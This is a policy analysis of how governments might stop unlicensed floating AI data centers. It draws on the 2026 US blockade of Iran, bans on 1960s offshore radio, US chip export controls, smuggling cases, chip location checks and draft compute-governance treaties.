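The United States returned to the old categories in April 2026, about six weeks into its war with Iran, when it blockaded Iranian ports. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, announced the blockade on April 12, after peace talks failed, and began it the next day. CENTCOM (2026) promised to treat ships of all nations alike and to let ships going to and from non-Iranian ports pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz.

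On April 16 the US Navy extended its claims beyond the blockaded coast, declaring that it could visit, search and seize Iranian ships, ships under US sanctions and any ship suspected of carrying contraband "regardless of location". By then American forces had turned back 14 ships in 72 hours, according to Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Expands Iran Blockade With Global Boarding Powers, Broad ‘Contraband’ Crackdown*.

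The first reported seizure of a ship from China came three days later. The *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged container ship, had loaded at the Chinese port of Gaolan and again off Malaysia. The American destroyer *Spruance* intercepted it near the Iranian port of Chabahar. Central Command said the crew had ignored warnings for six hours. Saul (2026) reported in *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use by US, sources say* that security sources thought the ship was probably carrying dual-use goods but did not say which. Iran's military called the seizure "armed piracy", and China objected to the "forced interception".

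By May 23, US forces had redirected 100 ships, disabled four and let 26 humanitarian ships through, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Blockade of Iran Reaches Milestone of Redirecting 100 Ships* (2026). The blockade had involved more than 15,000 personnel and over 200 aircraft and warships, including two aircraft carrier groups. The United States lifted the blockade during talks in the summer and resumed it on July 14.

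Boardings have been rare in the second phase. In its first two weeks or so, US forces redirected 24 ships but boarded only two, according to IANS's *US Redirects 24 Vessels in Iran Blockade* (2026). Most ships evidently turned around when a warship or aircraft told them to, and they had good reason to, because the Navy was prepared to fire. In an early October statement carried by Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026), Central Command said it had destroyed 13 commercial vessels in 12 weeks, some for violating the blockade and others as part of the Revolutionary Guards' smuggling network.

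The blockade was still in force in late November, by which time US forces had redirected 158 ships and disabled six since July. On November 26, an American aircraft disabled the sixth, the Palau-flagged *Pacific Archer*, which had left Bandar Abbas, by firing at its stern and knocking out its propulsion. It was at least the 15th ship disabled since April, according to Associated Press' *US military says it disabled another ship that tried to breach naval* (2026).

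Central Command estimates that the blockade has kept Iran from exporting at least $30 billion of oil. But Iran has moved some of its trade to other routes. Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026) reports that on November 7 the command set up a 20-person task force to counter shipments of weapons, dual-use technology and other goods over Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea. Semblen's *US naval blockade of Iran, Iranian response* records a statement by Iran's first vice president later that month that much more cargo was clearing customs away from the southern ports. Tankers have also continued to transfer Iranian oil at sea, and on November 18 Central Command warned ships that take such cargo that it might act against them.

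### Computing equipment on the contraband list

The Navy's April 16 notice, distributed to merchant ships in JMIC's *Blockade Update* (2026), covers nearly everything a floating data center needs. The table lists the relevant entries, all of which are conditional contraband.

| Supply | Entry on the list | When US forces may capture it, according to the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Microelectronics and integrated circuits | Circumstances indicate a military end use |
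| Complete servers | Computing systems | Circumstances indicate use in military command, intelligence or cyber warfare |
| Power converters | Power electronics | Circumstances indicate a military end use |
| Generators | Power generation equipment | They would support military infrastructure or Iran's "war-sustaining economy" |
| Diesel | Refined petroleum products | No further condition |

The goods must also be going to territory that Iran owns or occupies. Within that limit, the list comes closer than any other existing rule to authorizing the seizure of accelerators on the high seas, although no seizure of AI chips under it is publicly known. A boarding officer would have wide discretion, because the same racks can run software for a hospital or an intelligence agency, and Iran's government could easily use a commercial data center for both. Capturing a generator would be easier to justify,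 because nearly any large one supports the economy.

### Legal objections

Iran's foreign ministry calls the blockade an act of military aggression and has cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. The law of naval war cannot resolve Iran's objection, because it regulates only how states fight, not whether they may use force. The blockade is therefore lawful only if the United States has a right to use force against Iran.

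The list's breadth is a separate problem. Lloyd's List's *US claims right to seize Iran-linked vessels anywhere beyond neutral waters* said it amounted to a total maritime embargo, since almost any industrial cargo could qualify. The United States has long treated goods that sustain an enemy's war economy as legitimate targets, but many other governments require a closer connection to the fighting. If fuel counts as contraband merely because the economy needs it, the special test for civilian goods has little effect.

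A country's wartime right to search ships may also weaken as the fighting fades. In 1951 Egypt was still searching ships in the Suez Canal for goods bound for Israel, more than two years after the two countries signed an armistice. The Security Council decided in Resolution 95 that neither side could reasonably still claim to be an active belligerent, and called on Egypt to end the restrictions. The United States has a better case for now, because its war with Iran is less than a year old and both sides still threaten to resume it. But President Trump has insisted that the war "militarily is effectively over", and the longer the calm lasts, the more the US position resembles Egypt's.

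### Why neither model suits peacetime

A few warships taking turns could watch a barge, so the number of warships would not be the main difficulty in blockading it. The gas-powered barge in the earlier example needs two or three ship visits a month, all to one place. In its first six weeks, the Iran operation redirected an average of 2.5 ships a day along an entire coast. Most supply ships would probably turn back without being boarded if their crews believed the warship might shoot.

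The law of blockade applies only in an armed conflict, and a company's Panamanian-flagged barge on the high seas is neither enemy territory nor operated by a state at war. Declaring a blockade around the barge would not create the required conflict, although firing on its Panamanian supply ship could start one. A government might instead claim self-defense against a dangerous cluster, but it would need to show much more than a missing license.

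Wartime powers would help only if the cluster served an enemy state. If the United States were at war with a country that trained military models on the barge, American warships could probably capture accelerators on their way there, and could seize the barge itself if it was a ship flying the enemy's flag.

A Security Council mandate would work in peacetime, and it could ban accelerator shipments and permit searches for them, neither of which the boarding agreements do. But the United States and China, whose companies run most of the world's largest clusters, could each veto a mandate to protect their own companies or an ally's. The Council would be most likely to agree if all five permanent members feared the same operator, as they feared terrorists with nuclear weapons when they voted for Resolution 1540.

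If the five permanent members did agree, the mandate's end date would matter a great deal, because a barge may stay at sea for 20 years. The Libya authorization initially lasted 12 months and ended when nobody asked to renew it. Resolution 2375 has no end date, so any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. An open-ended mandate for computing hardware would have the same protection, but the five governments would have to trust one another not to misuse a power they could not easily take back.

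## Stopping supplies in port, from offshore radio to AI chips

A government without a flag state's consent or a Security Council mandate can still forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to supply a ship at sea. European governments used this method in the 1960s against radio stations on ships anchored off their coasts. The United States uses a related method, export licensing, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Governments enforce both mainly in ports, offices and courts, where a ship's foreign flag gives its suppliers little protection.

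### Offshore radio and the 1965 agreement

In March 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music to Britain from a ship outside the territorial sea, which was then three miles wide. Soon over a dozen ships were broadcasting from off the British coast, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Shutting down pop stations*. They flew foreign flags, including those of Panama and Honduras, and earned money from advertising, which the BBC did not carry.

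International radio regulations already prohibited broadcasting from ships outside national territory, but the flag states did little to enforce them. European governments therefore targeted the people who kept the stations running. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) requires its members to punish anyone who sets up, operates, or knowingly collaborates with an offshore station. The table lists the forms of collaboration, with a rough equivalent of each for a floating data center.

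| Help that the agreement bans | Equivalent for a floating data center |
|---|---|
| Providing, maintaining or repairing equipment | Selling or installing accelerators and generators |
| Providing supplies | Selling fuel, food and spare parts |
| Transporting people, equipment or supplies | Running supply ships and crew flights |
| Ordering or producing material to broadcast | Sending the cluster data or computing tasks |
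| Providing advertising services | Selling the cluster's computing time |

Each member must apply these rules to its own citizens, even aboard foreign ships at sea, and to foreigners who help from its territory or its ships. The rules therefore cover a Danish engineer who repairs a transmitter on a Panamanian ship, but they cover a Spanish crew that delivers food from a Spanish port only if Spain has joined too. Helping a ship in distress or protecting human life remains legal.

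The agreement gives nobody the power to board a ship. It took effect on October 19, 1967, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, two months after Britain's ban.

### Britain's 1967 act

The British government introduced its bill in July 1966, a month after the fatal shooting of Reg Calvert, who owned a station on a disused sea fort. The shooting brought the stations bad publicity and hastened the government's decision to act, according to The National Archives.

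The resulting law, the UK Parliament's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, banned broadcasting from British ships and British waters. It did not apply to everyone aboard foreign ships on the high seas, but it punished British subjects who ran the transmitters there and people in Britain who helped them.

The ban on help covered supplying goods for the ship's operation or for the "sustentation or comfort" of the people aboard, hiring crew, and carrying goods or people to or from the ship "by water or air". A similar law could stop a company from flying crews to a floating data center by helicopter, which the rules on boarding ships cannot do. Prosecutors had to prove only that suppliers had "reasonable cause to believe" their goods were going to the ship, not that they knew. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, and company directors could be guilty through neglect.

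The act also targeted the stations' income. It made advertising on them an offence, and treated the offence as taking place wherever people received the broadcast as well as where the station made it. If a program implied that a company had sponsored it, the company had to prove that it had not. The act also made it illegal to publish the program times.

These offences still exist. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 366 Amendment 1* (2020), anyone who carries supplies or people to an offshore station now risks two years in prison, an unlimited fine and the loss of the vessel.

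### Which stations closed

The act took effect at midnight on August 14, 1967. All the remaining stations except Radio Caroline went off the air one by one that day. The table includes some stations that closed earlier and some that operated later.

| Station | Last broadcast | Main reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Radio City | February 1967 | A court ruled that its fort was in British waters |
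| Radio 390 | July 1967 | A court made a similar ruling about its fort |
| Radio London, Radio Scotland, Radio 270 | August 14, 1967 | The act was about to take effect |
| Radio Caroline, on two ships | March 1968 | A Dutch supply company seized the ships over unpaid bills |
| Radio Veronica and Radio Noordzee | August 31, 1974 | The Netherlands passed its own ban |
| Laser 558 | November 1985 | Its generators failed while Britain was watching its supply boats |
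| Radio Caroline, after returning in 1972 | November 1990, with a gap from 1980 to 1983 | It was short of money and equipment, and Britain was about to allow boardings |

The British act almost certainly caused the August 14 closures. The stations had listeners and working transmitters, and they stopped broadcasting within hours of the deadline. Competition cannot explain the timing, since the BBC did not launch its pop station, Radio 1, until September 30. But the act did not close the two fort stations, whose owners had already lost in court under an older law.

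Caroline survived the deadline by moving its base to the Netherlands, as Ship Technology's *Pirate radio* reports. Dutch suppliers could still help it when British ones no longer could. It lasted about six and a half months more before its debts stopped it. The loss of British advertising probably contributed to those debts.

The Dutch ban had much the same effect in 1974. Veronica, which had broadcast since 1960, closed, while Caroline moved its official base to Spain and stayed on the air. The bans were therefore effective against businesses whose owners and customers lived in the countries that passed them, but much less effective against a determined operator with access to another country's ports.

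A floating data center would be easier to shut down by blocking supplies than a radio ship, because it needs far more fuel and equipment, but its income would be harder to cut off. A radio station depended on an audience in the country that wanted to close it, and officials could identify its advertisers by listening. A data center's owner could use the computing power privately or sell it through a chain of companies to customers anywhere.

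### Later powers to board the radio ships

Britain first tried closer surveillance, placing a vessel near the radio stations Caroline and Laser 558 in August 1985 to record which boats supplied them. The crew did not need a right to board, because the authorities could prosecute the suppliers when they returned to port.

In August 1989 Dutch officials boarded Caroline's ship on the high seas, with British officials present, and removed much of its equipment. The station was broadcasting again within two months. The Broadcasting Act 1990 empowered British officials to board foreign stations in specified areas of the high seas from January 1991. Caroline had stopped broadcasting eight weeks before that date, in poor condition after the raid, so the new power may have hastened its end but was not the only cause.

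The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a similar power. States with jurisdiction under Article 109 may board the ship under the right of visit in Article 110, then arrest the ship and the people involved and seize the equipment.

These articles apply to a ship "engaged in" unauthorized broadcasting and do not clearly allow a warship to stop a boat bringing diesel to that ship, so governments still depend on national bans to control supplies. Governments agreed on the boarding power only after they had an international rule against the broadcasts themselves, and there is still no such rule against large AI clusters.

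### US export licenses and deliveries at sea

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports, treat sending an item out of the country "in any manner" as an export. Shipping chips from California to a barge on the high seas therefore counts as an export, even though the chips enter no other country. The regulations also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including most advanced accelerators from Taiwan.

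Anyone who exports a covered chip, or later sends it from one foreign country to another, must get any required license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS tightened its licensing rules on November 19, 2026. The table applies the new rules, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them, to racks on their way to a shipyard.

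| Shipyard | Company receiving the racks | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | European | Yes, because BIS has added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to its list |
| Singapore | Qualifying American | Generally no, but the exporter must report the transaction |
| South Korea | Chinese | Yes, because of the company's headquarters |
| South Korea | European, renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes, if the supplier knows this |
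| South Korea | European, with no such customers | Generally no |

BIS (2026) had already confirmed in guidance from May that the headquarters rule applies when the ultimate parent company is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The test for remote customers is new. It sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly four of the 379 racks on the barge in the earlier example.

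The last row of the table matters most for an unlicensed cluster. A European company could generally buy all 379 racks, install them in South Korea and tow them to sea without a US license. The US rules are meant mainly to limit China's access to chips, and they do not limit the size of a cluster.

Whether the export rules cover the tow itself is a harder legal question. BIS decides many cases by destination country, and the high seas are not a country. The regulations define a reexport mainly as a shipment between two foreign countries, and an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within the same foreign country. A barge towed from South Korea to the high seas does not clearly fit either definition. If it started serving Chinese customers there, its owner could argue that no reexport or in-country transfer had occurred.

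BIS would probably look to the barge's flag and owner instead. An existing license exception for ships' spare parts already makes eligibility depend on the ship's country of registration. That exception would not help the operator obtain accelerators, because it covers only equipment that a ship needs to operate. BIS has published no known guidance on floating data centers, but it could remove doubt about how its rules apply by requiring a license for any advanced accelerator going to a vessel or installation beyond national waters, wherever the owner is based. The United States could do this alone, without a treaty.

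Export licensing would have much less effect on the barge's other supplies. Ordinary gas engines and fuel usually need no US license unless the buyer or destination is under sanctions, and many other countries sell both.

### What port authorities can inspect

Customs officers have broad powers in port. American officers, for example, may board any vessel in US waters, examine its manifest and search every part of it. Exporters must file details of most cargo leaving by sea electronically at least 24 hours before loading. If something looks wrong, officials can hold a container, or order the carrier to unload it or bring it back.

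Cargo that is only changing ships can be harder to stop. Some countries do not require a license for it, and customs officers there may have no reason to seize accelerators that are under another country's export controls. Customs services everywhere open only a small share of containers, which they choose using declarations and intelligence. In the barge example, each of the 38 containers would hold about $30 million of equipment. Declaring that honestly would attract attention, but a smuggler could describe the contents as cheap office computers.

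A shipyard's home country has a second opportunity to stop the hardware when the barge leaves. Port officials normally have to clear a vessel's departure, and safety inspectors may detain a barge that is unfit to tow, but neither procedure is meant to control accelerators. A government could control them by treating the barge's departure as an export of the racks inside it and requiring the owner to name the site where the barge will operate.

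### How many chips get through

Export controls on AI chips have been enforced for several years, so they offer some evidence of how well port controls would work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers diverted about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

The estimate drew partly on 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips that CNAS found on three online marketplaces. Listings that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers may exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips, so the listings are much better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

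Juniewicz (2026), in *Diversion and resale*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or around a third of China's computing capacity. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz combined two calculations:

- **Diversion** starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Juniewicz discounts these for false or failed cases and assumes that authorities and journalists have detected somewhere between 10% and 80% of the total. The result is about 530,000.
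- **Resale** multiplies the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. The result is about 700,000.

The two results are fairly close, but they are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same cases. The assumed detection rate matters most, and its central value of 25% is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

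Later evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs services sometimes record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually wide. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the firm SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be over a million H100s.

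These totals are far larger than one floating data center would need. The barge in the example holds about 68,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Juniewicz's central estimate. An operator with good contacts could probably get that many despite export controls. But smugglers supply a large market in China through many small shipments as well as a few very large ones, while a single barge would need all its chips delivered to one yard.

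### Routes in recent prosecutions

In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American company Supermicro. Juniewicz estimates that these servers amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, twice the barge's capacity. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the group sold the servers to a front company and used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In the indictment, prosecutors state that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, but suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

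*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar pattern in four other federal cases, worth about $974 million together. A front company buys the hardware, the documents name a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. One front company was a Florida firm called Janford Realtor. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly helping to forge export documents (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

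*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research organization C4ADS, also identifies purchases by universities as a route. It draws on Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

A port search might not have exposed these schemes. If a container's servers match its declaration and the named buyer can legally receive them, customs officers have no reason to hold it. Someone would discover the crime only by checking whether the buyer still has the servers. Inspectors at a shipyard would face the same problem, because the racks might be legal until the barge left.

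### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to make those later checks routine. As of December 4, 2026, it was close to becoming law. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had approved on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

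The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators. The department could choose among several methods, including regular audits and electronic location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits would give owners time to prepare and argues that inspections should be random. The fake servers in the Supermicro case support this objection.

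The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

One method of checking location measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

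Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server 2 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away (300,000 km/s, the speed of light, × 0.002 s ÷ 2). An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying or moving its key. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

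Suppose a license requires the barge to stay in port and its chips to answer a server on the quay within 2 milliseconds. From 463 kilometers offshore, a signal would take at least 3.1 milliseconds to travel to the server and back, so the chips would fail the test, showing that the barge had left its approved location.

It probably could not show where the barge had gone. A typical connection through low-orbit satellites takes around 30 milliseconds, so the barge could be up to 4,500 kilometers away. A circle of that radius might include a dozen countries and a large area of ocean. A connection through a high-orbit satellite takes about half a second, and that delay gives almost no information about location.

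The operator could also disconnect the chips from the internet or refuse to answer a check. The failed check would alert the authorities but wouldn't stop the cluster unless the chips were designed to shut down. Officials would then have to look for the barge by satellite.

### Port controls compared with boarding

Controls on land have different weaknesses from boarding ships at sea, but they have a clearer legal basis and cost much less. A destroyer costs on the order of $200,000 a day to operate, while opening a container in port typically costs hundreds of dollars.

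| | Port controls and supply bans | Boarding at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The state's own territory, citizens and companies | Flag-state consent, or a specific exception |
| Main cost | Customs staff, investigations and delays to trade | Warships, trained teams and possible compensation |
| Accelerators | Can stop them before installation, if the law forbids the shipment | Can miss them, because they may leave port inside the barge |
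| Fuel | Can punish the supplier when its ship returns | Can stop a delivery before it arrives |
| Crew flights | Can forbid companies to operate them | No authority over aircraft in flight |
| Main gap | Ports and suppliers in countries that do not take part | Ships whose flag states refuse |

Port controls are most useful while the operator is still assembling the cluster in a yard. After the barge leaves, authorities in that port have to wait for its supply ships to return, and a single port within tanker range that is willing to supply it may be enough to keep it running.

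## What a boarding agreement for computing hardware would have to say

To stop supply ships before they reach a barge, governments would need a boarding agreement that covers computing hardware. Researchers have drafted treaties to control accelerators, but designed them mainly for data centers on land.

### What the existing proposals provide

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and monitored nearly all accelerators.

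The draft would require any group of accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, the threshold at which a training run would be monitored, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold at which it would be banned. A single rack like the one in the earlier example has about 180 H100-equivalents, 11 times the limit.

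Member governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved accelerators, and the technical body would have to approve the move. The presumption would be approval for sales between members and denial for sales to other states or to "entities outside a Party State". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase covers a company with an office in a member state and a barge on the high seas. A maritime agreement would have to specify whether the presumption depends on where the company is based, the barge's flag or the barge's position.

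The draft also lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence or about to do so. These include hacking, "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" and military strikes. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a government must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement identifying the target and the conditions for ending the action.

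The draft contains no boarding procedure. It does not specify which office a naval officer should call, whether the flag state must consent, how long to wait for an answer, or who pays if the suspicion proves wrong. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. Both versions anticipate that governments would divide the subject among several treaties, and a boarding agreement could be one of them.

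The inspection procedure in MIRI's draft could not fill the gap. It gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site on its territory. A barge on the high seas is not in any country, and a supply ship could reach it from the edge of the territorial sea in about 16 hours, which is less than the time allowed for admitting inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of advanced accelerators to countries that failed to meet international safety standards. A registry would record each chip's owner, and the last recorded owner would be responsible if the chip disappeared. Belfield wants to prevent any country from becoming a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven.

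Belfield's plan certifies countries, but chips on a barge beyond national waters have not entered any country. Members could treat the barge's flag state as the importer, so a country that registered unlicensed clusters would lose access to accelerators. But this would do little to deter a country with a large ship registry and few data centers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also focuses on sellers and buyers. A seller would need a license naming the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers. Cameras in data centers would confirm that the chips were still there. A buyer who diverted them could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments, though the ban would not deter an operator who had already loaded five years' worth of hardware.

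### Accelerators

The rest of this section examines a hypothetical boarding agreement that no government has proposed. It draws on these proposals and on the existing treaties for weapons materials.

The agreement would first need a list of cargo, which should define accelerators by performance instead of model name so that it would not need revising for each new model. Inspectors could identify them from labels and serial numbers. Because lawful data centers use the same racks, the agreement would also need a quantity threshold and a test of where the racks were going.

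MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a very low threshold for boarding a ship. One tray from the racks in the earlier example has about 10 H100-equivalents, so two trays would exceed the limit, and a warship could stop a freighter over equipment that weighs at most 150 kilograms and fits in a car.

A higher limit makes it easier to avoid boarding by splitting a shipment. If navies could board only ships carrying more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, an operator could deliver 340 racks in 68 trips of five racks each. Under MIRI's limit, the operator would have to carry one tray at a time, which would take more than 6,000 trips.

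The agreement could use both numbers, requiring owners to give notice of any shipment above 16 H100-equivalents but allowing navies to board only shipments above 1,000. All deliveries to the same site within 12 months would count together, so the operator's second load of five racks would cross the boarding threshold.

According to Fudan University's account of press reports from March, the U.S. Commerce Department was working on a plan to license AI chip exports by how much computing power a company intended to acquire. The department withdrew the plan before issuing it. The rule it adopted in November sets a quantity threshold only for suppliers whose customers rent computing power to Chinese companies.

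### Generators and fuel

MIRI's draft defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment, but it restricts sales only of chips and chipmaking machines. That is sensible, because a small town might buy the same gas engine for its power station as a barge would use. No quantity threshold would separate the two uses, and a boarding party could not tell from the engine where it was going.

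Power equipment and fuel should count as suspect cargo only when bound for a site that the members have already designated as an unlicensed cluster. For a barge, the members would publish its position and registration number, then give its operator perhaps 30 days to get a license or move the accelerators to a declared facility. If the operator did neither, members could stop generators and fuel bound for the barge. Under the American wartime list, whether generators can be seized also depends on whom they would supply.

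Publishing the designation would also help in court, because a fuel company that sold to the barge afterwards could hardly claim not to know what it was supplying.

A complete fuel ban would endanger the people on board, who need lights, pumps and fresh water. If we assume these use half a megawatt, the barge needs about 2 tonnes of liquefied natural gas a day instead of 190. The agreement could allow that much fuel. The operator might divert the power to the accelerators, but half a megawatt would run only three of the racks.

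### Crews

A list of suspect cargo should not include people. The 60 workers on the barge may not know whether it has a license. Human rights law protects them from arbitrary detention and guarantees their freedom to leave any country, and maritime labor law entitles seafarers to passage home when their contracts end.

A boarding agreement would have to say explicitly whether the crew may be detained. In 2002, with Cambodia's permission, a French warship stopped the *Winner*, a Cambodian-flagged freighter suspected of carrying cocaine. French forces confined the crew aboard for 13 days on the way to Brest. In *Medvedyev v. France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this detention was unlawful, because Cambodia had authorized action against the ship without clearly covering the people on it. A flag state's consent to seize computing hardware would likewise not justify detaining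 the crew.

Governments could reduce the supply of workers in other ways. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says duties not to assist banned research "travel with people and organizations". An engineer from a member state who helped with banned research in a non-member state would still be breaking the law at home. The draft treaty's duties concern research, so they might cover an engineer who trained models on the barge but not its cook or diesel mechanic. A boarding agreement could require members to punish companies that knowingly staffed a designated site, as Britain did with offshore radio.

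Under such a rule, a boarding party could record the names of a relief crew and warn them that the site was unlicensed. It could also turn their ship back if the flag state agreed, but the navy would then have to let another ship collect the existing crew from the barge when their contracts ended, so that they were not trapped at sea.

The workers could also be useful witnesses. MIRI's draft protects contractors and suppliers who report hidden accelerators, and offers them and their families asylum. An electrician leaving the barge could tell investigators how many racks were running, which a satellite image could not show.

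### Evidence and consent

A navy following a freighter would have only hours to work out where any accelerators aboard were going, but investigators in smuggling cases have usually done this long after the hardware arrived. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips through mobile networks, investigators in this and an earlier case reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

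The agreement could solve much of this problem by making the failure to give notice a violation in itself. An official could check a shipment against the registry in minutes. To request a boarding, a government would need specific reasons to believe that the ship was carrying more than 1,000 H100-equivalents without notice and that it was going to a site beyond national waters. Evidence of the destination could include a contract, an informant's report or a course that led to no port.

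The government would not have to show what anyone meant to do with the accelerators. MIRI's draft goes further and treats any unauthorized development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. That would often be wrong, since an operator might only want to rent out cheap computing power. A missing notice is a fairer test because both sides can check whether notice was given.

A false customs declaration could also count as evidence. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that 72 servers seized in June had papers describing them as "computer components". In October Malaysia intercepted another $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia requires a permit to ship AI chips of American origin, which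 gave its officials a rule to enforce that a boarding party on the high seas would not have without an agreement.

Tracking features on the chips would be of little use during the voyage because a crated rack has no power. Inspectors would have to open some crates and read the serial numbers.

The agreement could copy the existing treaties' four-hour deadline for a flag state to confirm a ship's nationality and, like Croatia's agreement, also apply it to the decision on whether to allow a boarding. A missed deadline would count as consent to a search and, if the search found unreported accelerators, to a hold of up to 72 hours. A flag state could still refuse a boarding, but it would then have to order the ship to a member's port for inspection, as Resolution 2375 requires for cargo suspected of breaching the North Korea sanctions.

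Registries should also promise not to deregister a ship while it is carrying unreported accelerators. If a fleeing ship then appeared in Russia's register, as the *Bella 1* did, it would be on two registers at once. If it used both flags, the boarding state could argue that it was stateless, though Russia would certainly disagree.

### Custody, compensation and review

Accelerators are awkward to confiscate because they are delicate and lose value quickly. If an owner depreciates $1 billion of them evenly over five years, they lose about $17 million in book value each month they are in storage. The boarding state might also want them for itself, which would give it a reason to find violations.

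The agreement should therefore let states take custody of the hardware without taking ownership of it. The boarding party would seal the containers, record the serial numbers and escort the ship to a member's port. The racks would be kept switched off at a declared facility, where neither the boarding state nor the host state could use them. The owner would have 90 days to sell them to a licensed buyer, and the proceeds would be held until a court decided who should get them. This would keep the accelerators away from the barge without destroying their value. Countries whose laws require forfeiture would have to make an exception.

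As under the 2005 SUA Protocol, the boarding state would pay for an unfounded seizure. At the rents assumed earlier, it would owe about $53 million for wrongly holding 340 racks for 30 days. That liability should deter careless boardings, but it might also deter all but the richest countries from making justified ones. Members could share the risk through a common fund, which would pay when the boarding state had acted reasonably on information that turned out to be wrong.

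MIRI's draft has no provision to compensate owners, and its review procedure is weak. An executive council would decide whether a Protective Action was necessary and proportionate. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. The version on the book's website would give the council 15 members and majority voting. The council could then rule against a powerful country, but its members would still be governments with their own interests in the case.

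An independent panel would be better suited to rule on detained ships. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea already hears urgent applications to release detained ships, mostly fishing vessels, in return for a financial guarantee, and it normally rules within about a month. A similar panel could order the release of a freighter within days, because the ship and its ordinary cargo would not have to wait for a decision about the server racks.

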